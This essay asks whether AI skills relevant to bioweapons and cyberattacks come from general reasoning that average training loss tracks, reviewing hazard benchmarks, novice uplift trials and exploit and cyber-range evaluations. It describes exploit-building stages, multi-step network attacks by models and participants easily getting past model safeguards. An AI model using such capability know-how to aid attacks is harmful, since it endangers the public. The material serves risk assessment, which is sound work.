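# Whether dangerous AI skills depend on general reasoning that average training loss tracks

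## The argument and the premises it needs

Large language models are AI systems that learn by predicting text. The most capable ones can also advise on laboratory biology and find flaws in software. Developers and governments want to know ahead of time when a model could give serious help to someone planning an attack. Every model's average error at predicting text can be measured early and easily, but people disagree about whether it indicates dangerous capability. Sceptics argue that text about weapons or computer intrusion is such a small part of what a model reads that progress on it barely changes the average. Others reply that dangerous tasks are hard mostly for ordinary reasons, such as failed experiments, plans with many steps and scattered facts, and that average error does reflect how well a model handles ordinary problems.

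### What average loss measures

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

The error at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Average loss is the mean of those errors over all $N$ tokens of a broad text sample:

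$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and natural logarithms give errors in nats. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 at one position, 0.5 at the next and 0.01 at a third. The errors are about 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61 nats, and their mean is 1.80. If the mean error falls by 1 nat, the geometric average of the probabilities given to the correct tokens rises to about 2.7 times its previous value.

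Developers rely on average training loss because it is so predictable. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that the large models of that time had an odd combination of predictable loss on a broad body of text and unpredictable specific capabilities. That is a reason to be cautious about using average loss to forecast any particular skill, dangerous or not.

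Post-training covers everything that developers do to a model after pretraining, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This matters because developers usually quote the loss from pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hold that pretraining supplies capabilities more or less indiscriminately and that post-training only makes them usable. The final pretraining loss could capture most of what matters if they are right, but it misses any competence that post-training itself adds.

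### The dilution problem

Split the tokens of the text sample into a share $f$ with hazardous content and a remainder $1-f$ without it. Average loss is then a weighted mean of the losses on the two parts:

$$L = f\,L_{\text{hazardous}} + (1-f)\,L_{\text{rest}}$$

If loss on the hazardous part falls by $d$ while loss on the rest stays put, the average falls by $f \times d$.

Suppose, for illustration, that one token in 100,000 is hazardous and that the model's average loss on those tokens falls from 3 nats to 2. This is a large gain, since the typical probability of the correct token rises from about 5% to about 13.5%. But the average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.00001 nat, for example from 2.00000 to 1.99999. An improvement of 0.001 nat on an unrelated 1% of the text would lower the average by the same amount, so nobody could tell the two improvements apart from the average alone.

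The result depends heavily on $f$, which depends on how broadly one defines the hazard. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a model by discarding training documents that matched a blocklist of terms. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the blocklist removed about 10% of the training data. If $f$ were 0.1, the same 1-nat improvement would lower the average loss by 0.1 nat, which is easy to detect. But much of the removed text was harmless, so the 10% figure shows how large $f$ can get when a filter also catches related science, not how much text is hazardous.

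Dilution is also a problem with averaging, and measuring loss separately on each subject avoids it. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and measured loss separately on medical articles, biology articles and papers from other fields. When they kept medical text out of training, medical loss worsened sharply, while loss on the other texts worsened little. Anyone with a suitable collection of hazardous text could do the same for a real hazard, but few people have such a collection, and few should.

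### The counterargument

The dilution arithmetic assumes that the model improves only on hazardous text. If a general advance instead lowers loss by 0.1 nat on every kind of text, average loss and loss on hazardous text both fall by 0.1 nat, whatever the value of $f$. Average loss can therefore be a good gauge of loss on hazardous text even when $f$ is tiny, provided the two losses move together. The argument must also connect predicting text about a dangerous task to being able to help with one.

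People tend to state the counterargument in pieces, and more often about capabilities in general than about loss. Put together, it needs three premises:

1. The hard part of a dangerous task is general skill, meaning competence that serves many domains, such as diagnosing a failure, planning steps or combining given information.
2. Average loss tracks general skill.
3. Rare facts do not hold the model back, because it learns them along the way or because someone can give them to it. A rare fact is specific information that appears in few training documents and that nobody could work out from common knowledge.

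The claim about rare facts does not follow from the claim about general skill. Even if troubleshooting accounted for nine-tenths of a task's difficulty, a model could still fail because it lacked one detail. That detail would then be the binding constraint, the factor currently limiting success, and better troubleshooting would help very little until the model had it.

#### Is the hard part general skill?

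The most direct statement that dangerous skills depend on general reasoning comes from computer security. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, describe an Anthropic model that was strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They write that they did not explicitly train it for this, and that the ability followed from general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". They also had the model search for flaws that nobody had yet discovered. Success on such a search rules out simple recall, because the model could not have memorised those flaws from its training text. A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How scary is Claude Mythos 303 pages in 21 minutes*, gives a looser version of the same reading, in which Anthropic was mostly making its model smarter and better at coding,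 and the dangerous skills emerged as a side effect.

In biology, the claim is usually about combining information. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a writer with a doctorate in neuroscience describes looking up a half-remembered protein in the public database of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and making little sense of the results. The writer had free access to the data but lacked the competence to use them, and the article claims that language models "democratize competence" by synthesising knowledge. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) similarly warns that malicious actors could misuse the same capabilities that make AI promising for scientists.

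None of this evidence separates general skill from knowledge. Carlini and colleagues did not aim at cyber ability, but a model that reads a lot of code and technical writing may well have gained security knowledge as it got better at reasoning. Stronger evidence would come from comparing models that plan and troubleshoot equally well but differ in the specific facts they know. If the better-informed models succeeded much more often at the dangerous task, that would count against the premise. A task limited by a person's practised physical skill in the laboratory, which text conveys poorly, would also count against it, because the model's general skill would be irrelevant or at least would not address the hardest part.

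#### Does average loss track it?

The evidence from computer security is less helpful here than it first appears. Carlini and colleagues credit improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, but post-training may have produced some of these without improving average loss. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) also describes average loss as, in effect, a weighted mixture of everything the model is supposed to learn. Two models could therefore have the same average loss even if one is better at recalling facts and the other is better at writing code.

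Even if average loss closely tracks general reasoning, it might give poor warning of dangerous skills. The LessWrong post *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* uses Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code as an example. According to the post, coding skill rose gradually from one model version to the next, but the ability people cared about, automating software engineering, seemed to arrive all at once when the skill crossed a threshold. In an illustrative task of 20 independent steps, where every step has to work and no mistake can be repaired, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 12% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes about 82%. The change in finished tasks could therefore surprise a forecaster even if average loss closely followed the reliability of single steps.

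The premise would be weaker if models with nearly equal average loss differed widely in general skill. It would also be weaker if post-training or more inference compute (the computation a model spends while answering) raised skill a lot, because the pretraining loss would not change. The second possibility is more worrying for anyone forecasting from loss alone.

#### Do rare facts hold the model back?

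Under this premise, a model can get the facts it needs in two ways. It may learn them in pretraining, even though they are rare or someone tried to remove them. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* expresses doubt that developers can build a filter good enough to stop a big model from guessing forbidden facts without hurting its performance on related tasks they care about. Alternatively, the user or a search engine may supply the facts. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that much, perhaps all, of the dual-use knowledge a chatbot offers is already available to anyone with above-average internet search skills.

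*On excluding dangerous information from training* takes the opposite side, arguing that dangerous information is fairly narrow and self-contained, so developers can leave it out without much harm to the model's other abilities. It also argues that a filter can miss some documents and still work, because models need many examples to learn anything. This last point may become less true over time. Rathi and Radford worry that a model that learns efficiently might pick up a subject from a few documents the filter missed.

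Researchers can separate the two routes by giving a model the same test twice, first closed-book, where it answers from its weights alone, and then open-book, where the prompt contains the needed facts. A model that passes closed-book has already learned the facts. If it fails closed-book but passes open-book, it failed because it lacked those facts, and they remain an obstacle unless a real user could supply them. A user may be unable to, either because they don't know which detail is missing or because it is not public. If the model fails both tests, it needs something other than more facts of that kind.

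The strongest evidence against the premise would therefore be a model that has strong general skill but fails because it lacks a fact its users cannot realistically find. Weaker evidence would be a model whose hazardous knowledge lags well behind its general scientific knowledge. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, concludes that general scientific proficiency overstates operational hazard knowledge. It divides questions on chemical and biological hazards into 304 hazard-specific items and 138 items of enabling knowledge, and it supports its conclusion with drops in accuracy of up to 16.8 percentage points from the full set to the enabling items. That comparison does not show that models do worse on the hazard-specific items, so it is only slight evidence against the premise.

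### Tests of facts and tests of troubleshooting

Researchers cannot publish an exam on how to build a weapon, so they use proxy benchmarks, which are sets of questions that are close to hazardous knowledge but safe to release. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely known example, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues built it with academics and technical consultants at a cost of more than $200,000. Its multiple-choice questions cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and each has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. The preprint has 4,157 questions and the later version in conference proceedings has 3,668, so scores on the two may not be strictly comparable.

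The question writers started from threat models, which describe how an attacker might proceed and where a language model might help. They then wrote questions about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the truly sensitive material. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and reviewers removed any they judged too dangerous to publish. This left the team with 122 biology questions that it kept private. Two open models scored about as well on these as on the public questions. Although two models are a small sample, this suggests that the public questions are a reasonably good proxy for more hazardous knowledge of the same type.

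WMDP's questions are a better proxy for dangerous knowledge than for the ability to use it. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning ability to combine that knowledge in the right sequence of steps. WMDP is mostly a closed-book test of facts, so it gives evidence about whether models know rare or fairly rare things, but hardly any about whether general skill is the hard part of an attack. The cybersecurity questions are a partial exception, since some of them require the model to reason about code.

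According to the article *Bio hazards*, the Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions that gauge whether the test-taker can troubleshoot experiments. The article calls this an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone. A model could do well on WMDP and badly on this test, and someone who had seen only the WMDP score would overrate it. Both are question-and-answer tests, though, so a good score on either doesn't show whether a person could do the laboratory work with the model's help.

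## What laboratory biology demands of models and of the people they help

Biology is a good place to test the premise that general skill is the hard part of a dangerous task, because much laboratory work is finding out why an experiment failed. Some researchers give models exam questions about failed experiments. Others give beginners a model and measure how much further they get than beginners with only the internet.

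### What troubleshooting involves

Suppose a student is growing an ordinary line of human cells and many of them start dying. To fix the problem, the student must notice it, list its possible causes, choose a test that would distinguish them, and read the result correctly. These stages draw on rare facts and general skill to different degrees.

To notice the problem, the student has to know what healthy cells look like under a microscope. Written descriptions help a little, but people learn this mostly by looking at a lot of cells. A model can help only if the student describes the cells well or uploads a photograph.

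Facts matter most when the student lists possible causes. Textbooks cover the common ones, such as contamination or an incubator at the wrong temperature, and they appear many times in any large model's training data. But the true cause might be a faulty batch of nutrient from one supplier. Reasoning could lead the student to suspect the nutrient eventually, but only someone who had heard about the batch would put it near the top of the list.

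Choosing a check mostly takes general skill. If four causes are equally likely, a check that splits them into two pairs always leaves two candidates, while a check for a single cause leaves three candidates three times out of four. A mechanic would reason the same way about a broken car. Reading the result takes both specific knowledge and general skill, because the student has to know what a normal reading is before working out which causes the result rules out.

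A simple formula shows how the two ingredients interact. Let $c$ be the probability that the true cause is on the student's list, and $r$ the probability that the student identifies it if it is there. The chance of success is

$$P = c \times r$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.8 and $r$ is 0.3, so the student succeeds 24% of the time. A complete list would raise that to only 30%, while perfect reasoning would raise it to 80%, so general skill is the main limit. If $r$ rises to 0.95, the student succeeds 76% of the time. Better reasoning can then add at most 4 percentage points, while a complete list would add 19. The premise could therefore be true of weak models and become false as their reasoning improves.

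Recent models still seem some way from that point, at least in choosing the next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) describes 20 tasks that the company Gamow Labs built from records of real drug discovery and genomics work. In each task, an AI agent (a model that works through many steps with software tools) receives the records that existed at a particular moment and must commit to a next step. The grading uses 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria tied to what the laboratory decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Reilly and colleagues conclude from trials with one-sentence hints that the agents already had the knowledge they needed.

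That supports the premise, although a hint can also leave the agent with less to choose for itself. The 41% is harder to interpret. Gamow Labs reworked any task that a model passed trivially, which lowers scores, and an agent may lose marks for proposing a sensible experiment that the laboratory did not run.

### What the troubleshooting tests measure

Discussions of biological risk more often cite three older tests. ProtocolQA is the protocol-troubleshooting part of LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice tests for biology research that is unrelated to Gamow Labs' LabBench. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers virology troubleshooting. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with organisms that infect people, including contamination control and interpreting results.

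The questions on the two pathogen tests are unusually hard to guess. Each one lists between 4 and 10 statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the correct ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Someone guessing at random on every statement would get a 4-statement question right one time in 16 and a 10-statement question right one time in 1,024.

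Specialists find them hard too. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on parts of the Virology Capabilities Test. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except a language model or a colleague. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, says that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025. With about three dozen experts, that means o3 beat all but about two of them.

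Scores have risen since then. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models in 2026 score 55% to 61%, about level with teams of top virologists. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 averaged 41%, compared with 31% for experts.

The meaning of a high score is less clear. SecureBio presents its virology test as a test of troubleshooting, but Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) classifies both pathogen tests as tests of knowledge and puts ProtocolQA under experimental design. Both descriptions are reasonable, because one virologist might remember seeing the same failure before while another might work out the answer, and they would get the same mark.

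All three tests also make one stage of troubleshooting easier by listing the possible answers, so nobody has to come up with a cause unaided, although judging whether an unfamiliar statement is true may still take a rare fact. Scores could have risen because models became better at diagnosing failures or simply because they learned more virology. Open-book versions of the tests would help separate the two explanations.

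### Novices with models at a desk

Zhang and colleagues also measured uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than with the internet alone. They recruited 57 biology novices. Ten of them, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English and psychology, answered short questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one longer coding task, either with or without models.

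The eight sets of tasks included LAB-Bench, both pathogen tests, a molecular biology test and a long virology design exercise. Participants had 90 minutes to 13 hours, depending on the task. Those in the model group could use and compare answers from several models, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Zhang and colleagues' main result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They label that interval as one for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without models. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4, so 4.16 is probably the odds ratio, and the gain in accuracy itself was somewhat smaller, though still large.

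On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they scored 10.4% and 41.3%. Novices with models outscored experts on both tests, but the comparison favored the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while experts had at most 30. On the molecular biology test, experts scored higher, with 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with models.

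Models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. The best model alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, nearly twice the score of novices using models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some novices probably overruled correct answers. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

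#### The exception in long-form virology

The virology design exercise was the only one of the eight sets where models did not help. Novices scored 0.582 on average without models and 0.534 with them, a difference that is not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key published paper, and they suspect that this made the exercise about interpreting the literature rather than finding it.

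If they are right, the exercise was in effect an open-book test for people. Technically trained novices who had the central facts in front of them did about as well alone as with a model. This suggests that a good part of models' help on other tasks is finding the relevant information.

But the small uplift doesn't show that facts were the hard part of the exercise. The task could still demand a lot of general skill, because these participants already had a fair amount of it. They could program and read a difficult paper. Uplift depends on what a person is missing, so someone who could not have followed the paper might have gained much more from a model.

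There are also problems with the comparison itself:

- Only 15 people did the exercise. The group with models was ahead on one of the six parts and behind on three, which could easily be chance.
- The instructions for participants left out a required section that accounted for 3 of the 10 marking criteria in the last part. Both groups had the same instructions, so this matters less for the comparison between them than for any comparison with models working alone.
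- Models working alone did not get the paper and had to find it themselves. Two of the four refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal counted as zero.

When asked what kind of help from models was most useful, 35% of participants chose explanations of concepts, 25% chose finding information and only 12% chose spotting errors. But in an automated analysis of their written responses, corrections of major errors were an estimated 37 percentage points more common with models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that error correction may explain the improvement better than explanations or information gathering. Correcting errors sounds more like general skill than recall, but this is weak evidence because the confidence interval runs from about 6 to 67 points and a language model did the labelling.

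Safeguards hardly limited access to facts. About 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them.

### Novices with models in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that, unlike those tasks, required hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and ran without their safety classifiers, which can block dangerous requests.

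The participants attempted five tasks: accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA molecules (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the main outcome was success at all three. Participants received goals but no protocols, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

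The table gives the results for everyone who entered the trial. A risk ratio above 1 means the group with models succeeded more often. The percentages for pipetting, cloning, virus production and RNA measurement follow from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues report.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
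| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The main result compares four successes in one group with five in the other. The confidence interval is so wide that models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because hardly anyone finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

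Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had also been too optimistic, expecting 27% of the group with models and 12% of the other group to finish. The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help.

The strongest evidence of some benefit comes from cell culture. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a risk ratio of 1.28 with an interval of 1.02 to 1.63. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. But Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit, and did not correct for testing several tasks, so this barely significant result deserves some caution.

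Models also helped people get started. The group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the four main tasks. After seeing the results, the researchers ran a statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task of this kind would be 1.42 times as high with models, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

### Hands-on skill as a third ingredient

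The two trials used models of similar generations, so better models cannot explain why novices gained so much more at a desk than in a laboratory. One possible explanation is that laboratory work requires hands-on skill learned through practice, which biologists often call tacit knowledge. This is a problem for any forecast that relies on average loss, because loss does not measure the skill of the person using the model.

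Some laboratory results fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn sterile technique, or how to judge the health of cells by eye, better from a demonstration than from text. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

The pattern across tasks fits less well. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture without a mentor, even though it was expected to be difficult because it relies on hands-on skill that people normally learn from one. Far fewer people succeeded at cloning, where much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right DNA fragments and chemicals before starting.

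For cloning, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

These mistakes are relevant to the premise about general skill because the researchers had given every participant the sequences of the available fragments and the target molecules, which a participant could have passed to a model. A model that still chose the wrong fragments probably failed to combine information it had, rather than lacking a rare fact. Recommending the right chemicals also takes some specialist knowledge, so weak reasoning may not explain all the mistakes. Novices are also less able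 to notice a wrong answer, so a model's errors would set back their laboratory work more than an expert's.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and the think-tank RAND. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and they conclude that hands-on skill was not the only barrier. They also compared these models with newer ones and found that advice became more accurate into 2026. In their main example, a model from mid-2025 recommends the wrong fragments and the wrong assembly method, while a 2026 model gets both right.

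A repeat of the trial with current models should produce more uplift if bad advice was holding people back, but better advice should make little difference if the main obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested this with novices and 2026 models, so the best available evidence about people at the bench comes from models more than a year old.

#### How strong a barrier is it?

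The dispute over hands-on skill is older than language models. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues from history that problems with expertise and organisation have held weapons programmes back. Zhang and colleagues cite the book when they describe specialised expertise and tacit knowledge as one of the most important historical barriers. On this view, correct instructions are of little use to someone who has never done the work, so a model that writes better instructions does not change much.

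RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) disputes how much protection this barrier gives. According to Hindustan Times, two RAND scientists demonstrated in December 2025 that commercially available models could help with the trickiest stage of assembling a virus's genetic material. This is evidence about the quality of the models' help, but not about how often a beginner could carry out the work.

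Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, dispute the idea that tacit knowledge is a single barrier. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they point out that people use the term for any know-how an experiment requires, and they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. If so, the struggles of past programmes with difficult work would be weak evidence about how someone would fare at something easier.

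In the laboratory trial, beginners with no teacher learned within eight weeks to keep human cells alive, which supports Jia and colleagues on foundational skills. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks, even though participants had advantages that an attacker might lack. The researchers had equipped the laboratory, supplied the materials and simplified some tasks, and nobody had to join the steps into one continuous project.

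In the same trial, each standard deviation increase in participants' scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning was associated with 1.91 times higher odds of succeeding at cell culture (95% interval 1.24 to 2.94). Prior biology experience made no detectable difference, but the trial admitted only novices, whose experience varied little, so an effect would have been harder to detect. These results suggest that general skill matters even in work that people think of as manual, though the test measured the participants' skill rather than the model's.

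Forecasters seem to think that laboratory success is only part of what it takes to cause an outbreak. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents considered the possibility that a future repeat of the trial would find that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

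Automation might eventually remove the need for hands-on skill. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments and a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks carried them out. Over six months and more than 36,000 experiments, the project cut the cost of making a standard test protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People chose the goal and set the limits on what GPT-5 could try.

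The largest improvement in that project came when GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data analysis tools, and a paper from the group whose record it was trying to beat. As in the virology exercise, missing information may have been holding it back. But the Ginkgo team switched to better biological materials at the same time, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from the information. The project also relied on an expensive facility whose staff knew the purpose of the work, and an attacker would have to find a facility that did not ask about it.

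## What multi-step cyberattacks demand

Computer security is a cleaner test than biology of whether general skill is the hard part of a dangerous task, because it doesn't require the manual skill that lab work does. A model can type commands itself and often sees within seconds whether they worked. If it fails, it probably lacks a fact, reasons badly or runs out of attempts.

An attack on an organisation's network involves at least three jobs. The attacker has to find a weakness in some software, build an exploit (a way of using the weakness to make the software do something it should not), and link many such steps to get from one computer to the data or control they want. These jobs depend on factual knowledge and general skill to different degrees, and the evidence that models have improved is stronger for some than for others.

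### Finding weaknesses

Finding a weakness in source code, the human-readable text of a program, is mostly careful reading. The reader works out what the code should do and notices where it could do something else. Textbooks cover the common types of mistake, and the code itself contains the program's details, so the reader can look up most of what they need. A rare fact can still matter, such as an undocumented quirk of an old component, but more often the difficulty is staying focused while reading an enormous amount of code.

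Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme that gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose skills Carlini and colleagues described. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

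These flaws were clearly hard for people and older tools to find, but earlier models might have found them too if anyone had paid for the search. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, raised this possibility when it reviewed the public evidence. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed each month. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the count reached about 1,500 in June, more than 3.5 times the record before the model's release. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so the rise could reflect more searching as well as a more capable model.

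Two other pieces of evidence in Epoch AI's review suggest that earlier models were already good at this job. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unprompted. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily checked code libraries, had already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

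If earlier models could find most of these weaknesses, the main limits may have been the money to run many searches and the time to check the results. Mythos Preview seems to help with the checking. Epoch AI concludes that it raises fewer false alarms than earlier models, partly because it is good at building exploits, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

### Turning a weakness into an exploit

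The evidence of a jump is much stronger here. Building an exploit usually takes several steps, each of which makes the next possible, so it requires planning and a lot of diagnosis when something fails. It also requires specialised knowledge of how the software and its defences work internally. Much of that knowledge is public, but far fewer documents cover it than cover ordinary programming.

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on two benchmarks that isolate this job by telling the model where the weakness is. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Each model receives the vulnerable software and the repair, and an automatic check tests which of 16 capabilities the model gains on the way to full control. All the models could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview gained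 full control for 21 of the 41, and no other model did so for any flaw on the same standard setup. One other model gained full control for two flaws with the help of proprietary software built around it.

The second benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 repaired flaws in widely used software. With a two-hour limit and the main defences switched off, Mythos Preview built a working exploit for the intended flaw in 157 cases. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the time, did so in 15. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws could lead to a full exploit, so 157 is roughly a quarter of the possible total.

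Both benchmarks give models the flaw that an attacker would normally have to discover, and the weaker models still failed. That supports the premise that general skill is the hard part, but it doesn't rule out that the weaker models lacked other knowledge. Exploit developers have their own methods, and Mythos Preview may simply have learned more of them.

One case is hard to explain as memorization. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create ExploitBench, and another expert had privately discussed a plan for exploiting one of the flaws and dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that plan, and Lee says no public information about that specific approach existed. This is only one case, though, and people tend to report the striking ones.

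A third test in the same report guards more systematically against models succeeding from memory. Cheng and colleagues took 12 thefts from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. They chose only thefts that came to light after the models' training data ended, so no model could have read about them in training. Each model had eight attempts to find the weakness and exploit it in a simulation. Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed in all 12 cases. It stole about $35 million in simulated money, compared with about $20 million for the next model. However, 12 cases is a small sample, and the models may have read about similar thefts.

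### Linking the steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, known as a cyber range, to test whether models can carry out an attack from start to finish. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes this range, named The Last Ones, as a sequence of 32 steps from a first survey of the network to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete all 32.

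*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one version of the setup, in which the 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones. The model works in a simple loop with standard security-testing tools and may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. No model can fit that much text in its context window, so the software condenses the earlier part of the record as the attempt goes on.

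A model needs few rare facts to attack the range. According to Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, quoted in the essay *How good is Mythos?*, the ranges contain security weaknesses often found in real organisations, such as outdated software and configuration mistakes. Thousands of public documents discuss problems like these. AISI keeps the range private, so no training document contains the facts specific to its network, and the model has to discover them by exploring. Beyond that, it mostly needs general skills: remembering what it has found, deciding what to try next, and noticing when a plan has failed.

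Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole range, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished, although *How good is Mythos?* reports that its best attempt reached step 28. So the rise from no completions to three looks more abrupt than the rise in average steps.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a version saved further into its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

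A small gain in reliability at each step could explain those numbers, as in the illustrative 20-step task. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need to get each step right about 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of its attempts, and about 98.4% of the time to finish 60%.

The real steps were probably not equally hard. The first Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished every step in three attempts, so its other seven attempts must have averaged about 18. The equal-difficulty model predicts about 12 for those seven. Mythos Preview seems to have got through the early steps fairly reliably and then got stuck on a few difficult ones. AISI's totals don't show whether those steps needed better reasoning or a less common fact.

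Models completed more steps as AISI let them use more tokens, which suggests that reasoning and persistence matter a good deal. AISI expects Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. Extra tokens add no facts to a model's weights, but they let it explore the network for longer, try more ideas and recover from mistakes. If most attempts had ended because the model lacked a fact that it could neither find nor work out, extra tokens should have helped much less.

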